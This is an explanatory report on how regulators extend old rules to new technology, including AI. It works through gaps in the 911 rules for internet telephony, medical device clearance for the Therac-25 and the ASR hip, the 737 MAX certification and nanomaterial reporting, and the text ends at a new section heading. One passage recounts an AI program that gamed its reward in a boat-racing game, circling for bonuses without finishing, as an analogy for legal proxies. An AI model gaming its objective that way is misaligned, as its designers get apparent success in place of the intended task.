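# Extending Old Oversight Rules to AI: Which Risks They Miss

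## How old rules are extended to new technology, and how to measure a gap

Governments control risky technologies, such as medicines, aircraft, telephones and firearms, through oversight regimes. Each regime is a body of rules with an agency or standards body that applies them. When a new technology arrives, regulators usually look for an existing category that it resembles and apply that category's rules, which lawyers call extending the law. An extension can work well for decades, but it can also leave a gap, meaning a risk of the new technology that the extended rules do not require anyone to assess, reduce or report.

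Artificial intelligence is the latest technology to be brought under older rules. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time; the best-known ones are made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so that it can act over many steps. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out those steps without a person approving each one. In late 2026, agents write and test software, operate websites and carry out long research tasks, singly or in large groups, and they often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same model can draft a contract or look for security holes in a computer network, so a regulator learns little from its intended use. Even its developer discovers some of its abilities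 only during training or testing, and is surprised by them. Governments and companies have nonetheless applied older regimes to these systems, including IT-security frameworks, which are catalogues of practices organisations use to protect their computers and data.

### What an extension carries over

An oversight regime has five parts. The category is the class of thing the rules cover, such as telephone service. The trigger is the legal fact that brings a particular product or activity under the rules, such as offering that service to the public. The third part is the evidence a firm must produce, such as a certificate, a test result or a written plan. The fourth is the definition of harm that officials use to judge the evidence, and the fifth is the agency responsible for judging it.

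Minnesota kept the same category, trigger, paperwork, idea of harm and agency when it extended its telephone rules from copper lines to internet calls in 2003. Vonage, a New Jersey company, sold a telephone service that ran over the customer's broadband connection. The state's commerce department complained that Vonage had no certificate of authority, had submitted no plan for calls to 911 (the American emergency number), had paid no 911 fees and had filed no tariff (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2003). The state's Public Utilities Commission agreed. It found the service functionally no different from any other telephone service and ordered Vonage to comply with every Minnesota rule on telephone service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Additional VoIP Regulatory Developments* (2003).

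A conventional phone number belongs to a wire that ends at a known address, and the emergency network relies on that link to find the right call centre. An internet phone customer, by contrast, could choose an area code from anywhere in the country and, with some providers, plug in wherever there was broadband. Judge Griffith (2006), writing for a federal appeals court in *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, explained that, as a result, the routers that direct 911 calls could not recognise area codes from elsewhere, and nobody had an easy way to locate the caller. A plan written to the old requirement could probably have satisfied Minnesota without settling where a travelling customer's call should go.

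### Why regulators extend anyway

The law professors Crootof and Ard observe in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that legal decision-makers overwhelmingly prefer stretching old law to writing new law or rebuilding a legal regime. Familiar categories are comfortable and easy to use, and people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree on how it applies to a particular case. The result is often fine. Crootof and Ard think that most existing law can apply to most new technologies most of the time, and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, reached a similar conclusion about AI.

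In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcast services, finally required internet telephone companies to provide 911 emergency calling. Its order, *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services*, calls this a "necessary extension" of its earlier actions and gives the practical reasons unusually plainly. The FCC already had general authority over communication by wire and radio, which Congress had granted partly to promote safety of life and property, and separate authority over telephone numbers, which these companies used. It could act quickly, and gave the companies 120 days to comply. It had been imposing 911 duties on new kinds of service since 1996, so it had relevant experience. Equipment built to locate mobile callers could also be reused at lower cost. Finally, the FCC thought it reasonable to expect any business that chose to connect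 to the public telephone network to provide 911.

Several providers also argued for equal treatment when they challenged the deadline in court, complaining that mobile and satellite companies had received far more time. Griffith replied that different technologies may reasonably bear different regulatory burdens, and the court upheld the deadline.

These are good reasons to extend old rules, and if the FCC had waited for a new statute, more emergency calls would have failed in the meantime. But they mostly concern what the regulator may do, how quickly it can act, and what experience it has. None of them is evidence that the new technology's risks match those of the old category. Somebody has to check that separately, and the check is easy to skip because extending the old rules is convenient.

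### Three accounts of how gaps arise

Crootof and Ard begin by separating three kinds of doubt that a technology raises about existing law, using the example of a self-driving car on a motorway. Whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to the car is an application uncertainty. Whether it should apply is a normative uncertainty, which depends on the rule's purpose. Perhaps it should not apply if it exists because human reflexes are slow, but it should if it exists to save fuel. Who should decide is an institutional uncertainty. This is hard to resolve because courts lack the general power to make law, legislatures lack the expertise, and the road-safety agency knows more about roads than about robots.

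Any of the three can leave a risk unaddressed. American federal gun law applies to the sale or transfer of firearms, because making one at home used to take more skill and money than buying one. A 3D printer removes that barrier, and the law doesn't cover people who make guns at home. A clear answer to the application question can also defeat the rule's purpose. Experts on the law of cyberwarfare concluded that civilian data is not an "object", since nobody can see or touch it. On their reading, an army may destroy a bank's records even though it may not destroy a bank branch.

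A rule that fits a new technology badly can also stay in force for decades. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no room to take them aboard and could not safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, yet the treaties still formally bind their parties.

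The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, traces the problem to a rule's wording. Lawmakers often use a proxy, a term or measure that stands in for their purpose because it is easier to check. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving, and it is useful even though some driving at 50 is reckless. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its terms from AI safety research, where what a designer wants, the objective the designer writes down and the behaviour that results can all differ. In the standard example, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. Instead, it drove in tight circles collecting bonuses, crashed into other boats and never finished the course.

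The legal counterpart is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted buyers of digital copying equipment to pay royalties on music. It expected digital tape to become the household standard, and it defined "digital musical recording" so as to exclude recordings on computer hard drives. The Rio, an early MP3 player, took its music from a hard drive. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, while admitting that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". The judges had applied the definition correctly, but it no longer had much to do with its purpose. The case casts doubt on new legislation as a remedy, because Congress had written the Act for a particular new technology.

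*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) is about how such fixes accumulate. Programmers take on technical debt when they ship hasty code that makes every later change harder. By analogy, a government takes on regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. In the paper's most recent example, from June 2026, the US Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic on national-security grounds, and the company had to cut off its latest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of relying on old laws.

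Their essay is advocacy, and it is easier to assert that a burden compounds than to measure it. Still, the idea fits the FCC's telephone order fairly well. The commission imposed emergency duties but put off the harder question of whether internet telephony was a "telecommunications service" or an "information service", which would determine most of the providers' other obligations.

Crootof and Ard's questions are probably the most useful for finding gaps, because each type concerns particular parts of a regime. Questions about application concern the category and the trigger, normative questions concern the definition of harm and the evidence, and institutional questions concern the agency. A regime that passes this inspection today may fail it in five years, because the proxies it relies on can drift.

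### Measuring a gap: 911 calls over the internet

Gaps can be compared by two lengths of time, the exposure period and the warned period. The exposure period runs from the first use of a technology under the old category to the date a binding rule on the missed risk takes effect. The warned period is the part of the exposure period after the first documented public warning. Measuring it separately distinguishes delay in acting on a known risk from ignorance of the risk. Crootof and Ard cite the case of lead in petrol, where experts recognised the danger to public health in the 1920s but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years.

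Internet telephony is a small test of how old rules extend to new technology. Vonage fought Minnesota's order to follow state telephone rules, and in October 2003 a federal judge ruled that those rules didn't apply because the company provided an information service, as Converge Digest's *Judge Releases Ruling on Vonage's Broadband Phone Service* (2003) reported. The FCC (2004) then overrode Minnesota's order on the ground that nobody could separate the service's in-state calls from its interstate ones. For some months after November 2004, callers had neither the state's 911 requirement nor a federal one. An appeals court later upheld the FCC's decision, including its override of the state's 911 requirements, according to eWeek's *Federal Court Denies Minnesotas Bid to Regulate VOIP*. The information service category left callers exposed because it carried no emergency duty. Extending the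 telephone category, despite its faults, would at least have raised the question of whether to require one.

The companies, which as Griffith noted "were not required to do otherwise", sent many 911 calls to administrative lines that nobody had staffed for emergencies. In February 2005 a teenager in Houston dialled 911 on a Vonage telephone after intruders shot her parents. UPI (2005) reported that she reached only a recording. Texas sued under its law on deceptive trade practices. According to JURIST's *Texas sues Vonage over 911 problems* (2005), the state alleged that Vonage had not adequately warned its customers. Vonage answered that it gave them ample information. The suit extended another old rule, which also brought its own definition of harm. Consumer law protects people from being misled, so a sufficiently clear warning might have satisfied it without any change to the telephone.

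In May 2005, a Florida mother whose baby had died told the FCC's commissioners that she could not reach 911 through Vonage when the baby stopped breathing. The commissioners voted 4–0 for the new rules (Converge Digest, *FCC Issues VoIP E911 Order*, 2005). Companies had until 29 July to tell customers about the limits of their 911 service and until 28 November to route the calls properly (FCC, 2005). The exposure period ends on 28 November because companies that misdirected calls before then were not breaking the rule.

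The starting dates are less certain. *Vonage Holdings Corp*, a company history, puts the launch in March 2002, but Vonage itself has given October. The earliest candidate for the first warning is *9-1-1 Calls for Voice-over-IP*, a paper that Schulzrinne (2003), a computer scientist at Columbia University, submitted to the FCC on 28 February 2003. One section covers what makes 911 different over the internet, including the lack of locality. If only a regulator's formal finding counts, the first warning is Minnesota's order of September 2003.

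| Measure | Counted from | Months to 28 November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure period | March 2002 (company history) | about 44 |
| Exposure period | October 2002 (Vonage's own date) | about 37 |
| Warned period | 28 February 2003 (Schulzrinne's paper) | 33 |
| Warned period | September 2003 (Minnesota's order) | about 26 |

The warned period is more than half of the exposure period whichever dates we use, and nearly nine-tenths of it if we use the company's launch date and the earlier warning, so ignorance explains little of this gap.

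Part of the period after the warning was spent on a voluntary fix. In December 2003 the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) and an industry coalition reached an agreement that included a pledge to route calls to emergency centres within three to six months, according to Internet News' *VoIP Players to Tackle 911*. The pledge apparently allowed calls to go to a centre's ordinary ten-digit office number. Urgent Communications' *NENA calls 10-digit PSAP calls unacceptable* reported that NENA's board later called this practice "unacceptable" for customers at fixed addresses with local numbers, and added that better techniques were readily available. The experience of cable companies supports this. Light Reading's *Cable Meets FCC's New VoIP E911 Requirements* (2005) pointed out that they met the new rule on the day it appeared, because their technical specifications already included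 full emergency calling.

Counting months is a limited way to measure danger because it gives every month equal weight, while the number of people at risk was climbing steeply. Vonage had 125,000 lines in early 2004 and more than 1.6 million by April 2006, and its total more than tripled during 2005. The count also leaves out danger that remains after the exposure period ends. The FCC required companies to send only a customer's registered address, because they could not reliably detect where a travelling customer was. Shortly before the deadline, the FCC also let companies keep existing customers who lacked full emergency service, though Internet News' *Court: VoIP E911 Deadline Stands* reported that it expected them to stop signing up new customers in areas without that service. Four months after the deadline, Vonage's chief executive told a congressional subcommittee that enhanced 911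 service reached 70 per cent of the company's lines (Citron, 2006, *Oral Statement of Jeffrey A. Citron*).

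## Approval because a product resembles an older one

Minnesota's officials found that internet calls worked like telephone calls, so they applied the telephone rules. American medical device law makes this kind of judgement routine. A company can sell most new devices by showing that they resemble one already on the market, and the older device's record then replaces tests on the new one. Aviation regulators allow something similar when a manufacturer updates an existing aircraft. This saves a lot of time and money and usually does no harm, but it fails when the new product changes what made the older one safe.

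### How a device borrows evidence

Congress set up the system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines and medical devices, sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes toothbrushes, class II includes infusion pumps, and class III contains the most dangerous devices. A class III device is supposed to need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, without relying on any other product, that the device is safe and effective.

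For most other devices that need a review, the maker files a notice at least 90 days before selling, called a 510(k) after a section of the statute. Congress intended the notice as little more than advance warning, according to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It has since become a review, and nobody may sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market.

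Under the FDA's guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the maker picks an older device, called the predicate, and describes how the two compare in specifications, materials and technology. FDA reviewers check that both have the same intended use, though a different group of patients or a different disease does not automatically count as a new use, and then compare the technology. If the maker has significantly changed the materials, design, energy source or some other feature, it must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the change does not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA can ask for clinical data, but since 1997 the law has limited it to the minimum that would support a finding of equivalence. A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III.

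The FDA says that when it reviews a new device, it relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate, the older device used for comparison, was reasonably safe and effective, but often it never made such a finding. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, point out that many predicates have never had a safety assessment, because the chain of comparisons can run back to devices that were on sale before the 1976 law. Clearance then means only that the new device seems no worse than the old one. Even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court condemned it.

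Each cleared device can be the predicate for the next, so small differences add up along the chain. If every new model has a part 5 per cent larger than the same part in its predecessor, after fifteen models the part is about twice its original size, although nobody has compared the last model with the first. Makers can also use several predicates at once. Some used to take the intended use from one device and the technology from another, a practice called splitting predicates. Bierman and Buenafe reported in *Medical Device Update* that the FDA ruled this out in its 2014 guidance.

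### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together its history from lawsuits and government files. AECL and a French partner had earlier made the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer to existing French machines. The computer made the machines more convenient, but they could work without it, and they kept the original interlocks, the circuits and mechanical catches that stop the beam from firing when something is out of place.

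AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer. It used software for much of the checking of the machine and chose not to duplicate all the old hardware protection. Some of the software came from the two earlier models.

To make X-rays, the machine needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one it uses for electron treatment. A target turns the beam into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbs much of the output. Both sit on a turntable, which moves them out of the beam's path for electron treatment. If the strong beam fires while they are out of its path, the patient gets a massive overdose.

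The FDA required only a 510(k) notice for the Therac-25. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows that the agency found the machine substantially equivalent on 22 March 1983, under the classification "Couch, Radiation Therapy, Powered", which describes a motorised treatment table. The agency cleared it again, as a linear accelerator, on 24 June, 81 days after the filing, according to 510k Database's *K837347 LINEAR ACCELERATOR THERAC 25*.

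In its own safety analysis that March, AECL had left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not justify the number.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave massive overdoses to six patients in Georgia, Ontario, Washington State and Texas. The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, are the best understood. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. She made the change during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program did not register the change and kept the settings for the strong X-ray beam. Another part did, and moved the turntable to the electron position.

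The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The screen showed an underdose and the words "Malfunction 54", which none of the clinic's manuals explained. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. The man died of complications five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault caused an overdose in another patient at the clinic, who died on 1 May.

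The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same mistake. Fuses on the University of Chicago's machine blew whenever a new class of students started using it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing entries on the screen. Independent interlock circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The machine's years of clinical use were evidence about the software and interlocks together, and provided very little evidence about the software alone. The interlocks had probably also helped to hide the fault, since a blown fuse gives people little reason to suspect the program. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, so engineers cannot carry it over by reusing the code.

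After the Ontario accident in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange striped burns that winter, hospital staff relied on that claim in ruling out an overdose.

Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL in November 1985 for an interlock independent of the computer, but AECL did not fit one. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and spent months reviewing AECL's plans to correct it. In January 1987 a different software fault caused the sixth overdose. As Leveson and Turner recount, an FDA official then admitted that the agency could not possibly find every way in which the software might fail. On 10 February the FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked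 AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment. AECL issued its final plan, which included the hardware protection, on 21 July 1987.

### The DePuy ASR hip

An artificial hip has a ball fixed to the thigh bone and a cup set in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both are metal, usually a cobalt-chromium alloy. Surgeons hoped that large metal bearings would wear slowly and seldom dislocate. But as the surfaces rub together, they can shed tiny particles, which can inflame the surrounding tissue and raise the level of metal in the blood.

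The FDA knew that it lacked evidence about such hips. It put them in class III in 1987, although a panel had advised that a performance standard would be enough (Federal Register, 2013). In August 2001 another panel recommended leaving them there because there was too little information to support a lower class. Makers could still use the 510(k) route, because the 1976 law kept it open to older types of class III device, and anything substantially equivalent to them, until the FDA formally called for full applications. Congress told the agency in 1990 to draw up a schedule for finishing this work, but 19 types of device were still waiting in December 2012.

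DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used that route for its ASR hip. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists three older devices as predicates: DePuy's Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup line, a metal hip from Wright Medical, and DePuy's Ultima heads and adapter sleeves. The company based its claim of equivalence on similarities in "design, material composition, and intended use". It compared the ASR with the Pinnacle's cup liners, although the ASR's cup was a single piece with no separate liner. DePuy cited no clinical study in the summary. The FDA cleared the hip on 5 August 2005.

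The new hip then became a predicate itself. In January 2008 the FDA cleared another cup, the ASR 300, partly because it resembled the 2005 product. According to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA filings, DePuy stated that the cup did "not raise any new issues of safety or effectiveness". The ASR XL, which the FDA cleared that July, had seven predicates, including both earlier ASR cups, as Innolitics lists them. By then there had been bad news from Australia, whose national registry follows joint implants after surgery. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of press coverage of the ASR, dates the registry's first report of high revision rates to 2007. (A revision is a repeat operation to repair or replace an implant.)

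Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA files to trace the ASR XL hip's predecessors back more than five decades. They found 95 devices, including 52 different cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. The registry for England and Wales reported in 2010 that surgeons had revised about 13 per cent of ASR XL hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy had withdrawn the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

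About 93,000 people received some version of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences. If the British figures held for all of them, the ASR led to roughly 9,000 more repeat operations within five years than ordinary hip implants would have. This estimate is crude because the versions and the patients differed. The rates compare the ASR with hip implants in general, so they cannot show which product in the chain introduced the fault.

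In February 2016 the FDA closed the route for total metal-on-metal hips. Its final order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), gave makers until 18 May to file full applications or stop selling. The agency met a legal requirement to consult a panel by citing the August 2001 meeting, so it had received the advice it needed four years before it cleared the ASR.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

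An airliner needs a type certificate, which records the regulator's finding that the design meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the first one for the Boeing 737 in 1967. A manufacturer that changes a certified design can apply to amend the certificate. It must show that the changed parts are safe, but much of the unchanged design can remain under older rules. The FAA approved the 737 MAX this way in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo. An aircraft that flew like earlier 737s would also spare airlines expensive pilot training.

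The MAX did not fly quite like earlier 737s, because its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing found in test flights that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where a given stabiliser movement has less effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

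The change more than quadrupled the software's authority. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, Boeing also dropped a second condition for activating MCAS, which left it dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor. That sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The software could also act again after a pilot had corrected it, so a faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing did not carry out a correspondingly thorough new safety assessment, and key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

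Boeing's safety case also relied on pilots' training for earlier 737s. Crews had trained for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the tail surface keeps moving by itself, and Boeing assumed they would recognise an MCAS failure as the same problem and react within about four seconds. But an MCAS failure started and stopped, and it came with other, confusing warnings. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. According to JURIST, congressional investigators identified faulty assumptions by Boeing, including the one about pilots unfamiliar with MCAS.

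A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The House transportation committee concluded that no single failure caused the 346 deaths (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*).

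That finding limits what we can conclude from the crashes about amended certificates. MCAS was a new feature on the MAX, so Boeing had to justify it even under an amended certificate. A new certificate would have required a wider review, but the same engineers could have made the same assumptions. The amended certificate had its main effect through the commercial pressure to keep the MAX similar to its predecessors, which gave Boeing a reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition.

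Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The Act also directs the agency to require, for significant changes to existing airliners, new safety assessments that assume realistic pilot response times.

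### How long people were exposed

The table gives exposure and warned periods for the three products, as for internet telephony. The count starts at clearance for the two medical devices and at the first commercial flight for the 737 MAX.

| Product | Exposure period | Months | First warning | Warned months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 22 March 1983 to 21 July 1987 | 52 | Canadian regulator's letter, 8 November 1985 | 20 |
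| ASR hip (United States) | 5 August 2005 to 18 May 2016 | 129 | Australian registry report, September 2008 | 92 |
| 737 MAX | 22 May 2017 to 27 December 2020 | 43 | FAA emergency directive, 7 November 2018 | 26 |

Each row depends on which dates are chosen. The Canadian letter went to AECL, not to the public. If only the FDA's May 1986 declaration counts as a warning, the Therac-25's warned period falls to about 15 months. The requirement used as the row's end date applied to only one manufacturer, so the gap lasted longer for other computer-controlled radiation machines.

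Ardaugh and colleagues date the registry's first report on the ASR XL to September 2008. Counting from the 2001 panel instead would place the whole exposure period after a warning, although the panel had found that evidence was missing, not that the product was failing.

Both products also went out of use before the rules changed. DePuy stopped selling the ASR after about 60 months on the American market, and regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, after about 22 months of passenger service. After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive on how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor but left MCAS unchanged, and the second crash came four months later.

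### The case for relying on resemblance

The lawyer Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the 510(k) route as the right approach for most medical devices. About 98 per cent of the devices that need a review before sale go through it, and the great majority never cause harm like that caused by the ASR. If every new catheter or adjusted bone screw needed a full trial, patients would wait years for improvements, and some would die before getting them. Small companies might not make the improvements at all.

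Much of this is persuasive. When a maker changes a detail whose effects engineers understand, repeating every test adds almost no information. The record of low harm is harder to judge because harms went largely unreported for a long time. According to Leveson and Turner, government auditors found in the 1980s that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The law did not require hospitals to report them until 1990. The National Academies point out more generally that when surveillance is weak, a lack of reported injuries is poor evidence of how well the review works.

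The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) puts the ten-year risk of recall at 25 per cent for hip and knee devices that came through the 510(k) route. Companies recall products for many reasons, some of them minor, so this figure alone doesn't show how serious the problems were. The FDA's recall classes don't cleanly separate the serious cases either. *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) places the ASR XL recall one level below the most serious class.

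Hip revision rates can be used to estimate how many patients trials would need. If 13 per cent of ASR hips and about 3 per cent of other hips are revised within five years, then by the standard formula a trial with about 110 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. AAOS reports that the FDA authorises about 100 new or significantly modified hip and knee devices a year. Trials of that size for all of them would need some 22,000 patients a year. There would be enough patients, since American surgeons were replacing about a million hips and knees a year when UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) appeared.

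Time is the bigger problem. A five-year trial that began in August 2005 would have ended at about the time of the recall. Waiting for it would have spared most of the American patients who received the hip in the meantime, but the same requirement would have delayed every good device too. Trials might not need to run that long. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, say that the ASR's high revision rate was already evident after nine months in the Australian registry. They also support a registry sanctioned by the FDA. Releasing a new hip to a limited number of surgeons and following every patient might catch a failure of this size at much lower cost than a full trial, though it would be slower to reveal rarer problems.

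Premarket approval is stricter, but it would not fully solve the problem. Rita Redberg, senior author on the hip study, told UCSF that it does not always involve randomised trials. The ASR is also a poor example of the system Shapiro defends, because Congress never meant class III devices to keep using the 510(k) route. Shapiro's defence works as an argument against requiring full trials for every device, but it does not help a reviewer identify the few devices whose differences from older products matter.

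### Which evidence depended on something that changed?

A list of similarities is a poor way to find devices that lack a safeguard their predecessors had. The Therac-25 shared software with the Therac-20, and a reviewer who compared the programs would have found the resemblance reassuring. The danger came from removing the Therac-20's hardware interlocks. To find it, a reviewer would have had to ask why the older machine had been safe and check whether the reason still applied.

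Each piece of evidence from an older product should be checked separately to see whether the conditions it depended on still hold. The Therac software's clinical record depended on independent interlocks, which AECL had largely removed from the Therac-25. Boeing's early assessment of MCAS depended on the system moving the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and its confidence in pilots depended on a failure looking like one they had practised. Once the limit and the symptoms had changed, Boeing needed new evidence on both, however closely the rest of the aircraft resembled earlier 737s.

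Some products in the ASR's long line of predecessors may have had no safety evidence to pass on, only findings that they resembled still older products. A reviewer therefore has to trace each claim back to an actual test or a record of use, and then ask, as in all these cases, which of the older evidence depended on a feature that has since changed.

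## Legal triggers that miss the hazard

The makers of the Therac-25, the ASR hip and the 737 MAX all had to submit a file to a regulator. Some products never reach a regulator, because a regime applies only when its trigger is present. The trigger might be making a substance that is not on an official list or, in the EU's AI law, placing a system on the market. A trigger is usually a proxy for the danger, so when a new technology brings the danger without the trigger, a company can obey the law in full and never have to tell anyone about the risk.

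### Old chemicals in very small pieces

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the main American law on industrial chemicals. Under it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of substances already in commerce. A company must give the EPA at least 90 days' notice before making a substance that is not on the inventory, and the agency can then restrict the substance or demand tests. Listed substances can usually be made without notice.

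Nanomaterials have structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Chemical reactions happen at a material's surface, and smaller particles have more surface area for their weight. If round particles shrink from 1,000 nanometres across to 10, each gram has a hundred times as much surface area. The extra surface can make a material more useful, but also more toxic. Titanium dioxide is a common white pigment. In 2011 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, an American research agency, recommended a workplace limit for very fine titanium dioxide that was one-eighth of its limit for larger particles.

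EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains how the agency would treat nanoscale materials. TSCA defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", which the agency takes to mean its atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Diamond and graphite, both carbon, are therefore different substances, as are two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. Particle size is not part of this identity, so a nanoscale powder of a listed chemical is an existing chemical, and its maker does not have to notify the EPA even if the powder behaves differently. The maker of a nanomaterial with a new molecular identity does have to notify the agency, but once the material is on the inventory, the listing covers every other size too.

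The EPA acknowledged in the same document that a chemical's form might matter in judging risk. The wording of the statute also supported the EPA's reading, though some disagreed. An industry panel had argued for that reading. Environmental Defense (2006), the campaign group now called the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), had written to the agency's top lawyer arguing that engineered nanomaterials were new substances.

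The same law did cover carbon nanotubes, whose atoms form a different structure from those in graphite. *Nanotubes Deemed Different From Carbon* (Erickson, 2008) reported that nanotube makers had to file a notice with toxicity data. By 2024, companies had submitted more than 275 nanomaterials as new chemicals, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. The EPA has limited the uses of some of them and required protective equipment or testing for others. It could do so because their molecules were new. Their size, which was the reason for concern, did not affect whether the law applied.

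### What the 2017 rule required

The EPA first asked companies to volunteer what they knew through its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*, which began five days after the 2008 statement. The EPA (2015) later estimated that the program drew information on only about 10 per cent of the nanomaterials that might have been on the market. The agency could also issue "significant new use" rules, which require notice before a company puts a chemical to a new use. But EDF (2009) pointed out that these rules cannot cover a use that is already under way, and that each one needs its own rulemaking.

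EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), a general rule that took effect on 14 August 2017, required companies to report once on each nanoscale form they made or processed. Each report had to include the substance, quantity, production method, uses and likely exposure, as well as any health and safety information the company already had.

Companies did not have to test anything. They were supposed to report a new form 135 days before making it, but the EPA said they could start production sooner. The agency presumed neither harm nor safety, and planned to use the reports to decide whether it needed to do more. Companies with annual sales below $11 million were exempt.

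The rule's new trigger has its own problems. It covers solids with particles in the 1 to 100 nanometre range, but only if the material has some property that larger particles lack and the company makes it at that size partly to get that property. The company's reasons make no difference to how the material affects a worker's lungs. The EPA answered that a change in how a material performs generally comes with changes in how it affects living things. That is plausible, but it means the rule uses commercial purpose as another stand-in for toxicity.

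A company that alters a material must report again only if the change is large. In the EPA's example, a powder has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 5 in its measurements. A new version could count as a separate form at 85 square metres, seven standard deviations higher, if the company had also changed the process and the average particle size enough. A version at 80 square metres would not qualify on this measure, although it has 60 per cent more surface area than the original. A lower threshold would have led to more reports for batches that differed only slightly, which the EPA wanted to avoid.

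EDF (2017) broadly welcomed the rule but objected that it left out nanoparticle clumps larger than 100 nanometres, even though these can break apart during use. Birla Carbon's *TSCA Section 8(a) Information Gathering Rule on Nanomaterials in Commerce* (2018) records that the makers of carbon black, a fine soot-like powder, concluded that their product fell outside the rule.

The EPA had forecast 285 reports a year for the period that began in September 2020. It received 27 in three years, and only 37 companies had reported since 2017, according to the EPA. The totals alone don't show whether companies introduced few new forms or whether many were exempt or didn't comply.

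### Plants without pest DNA

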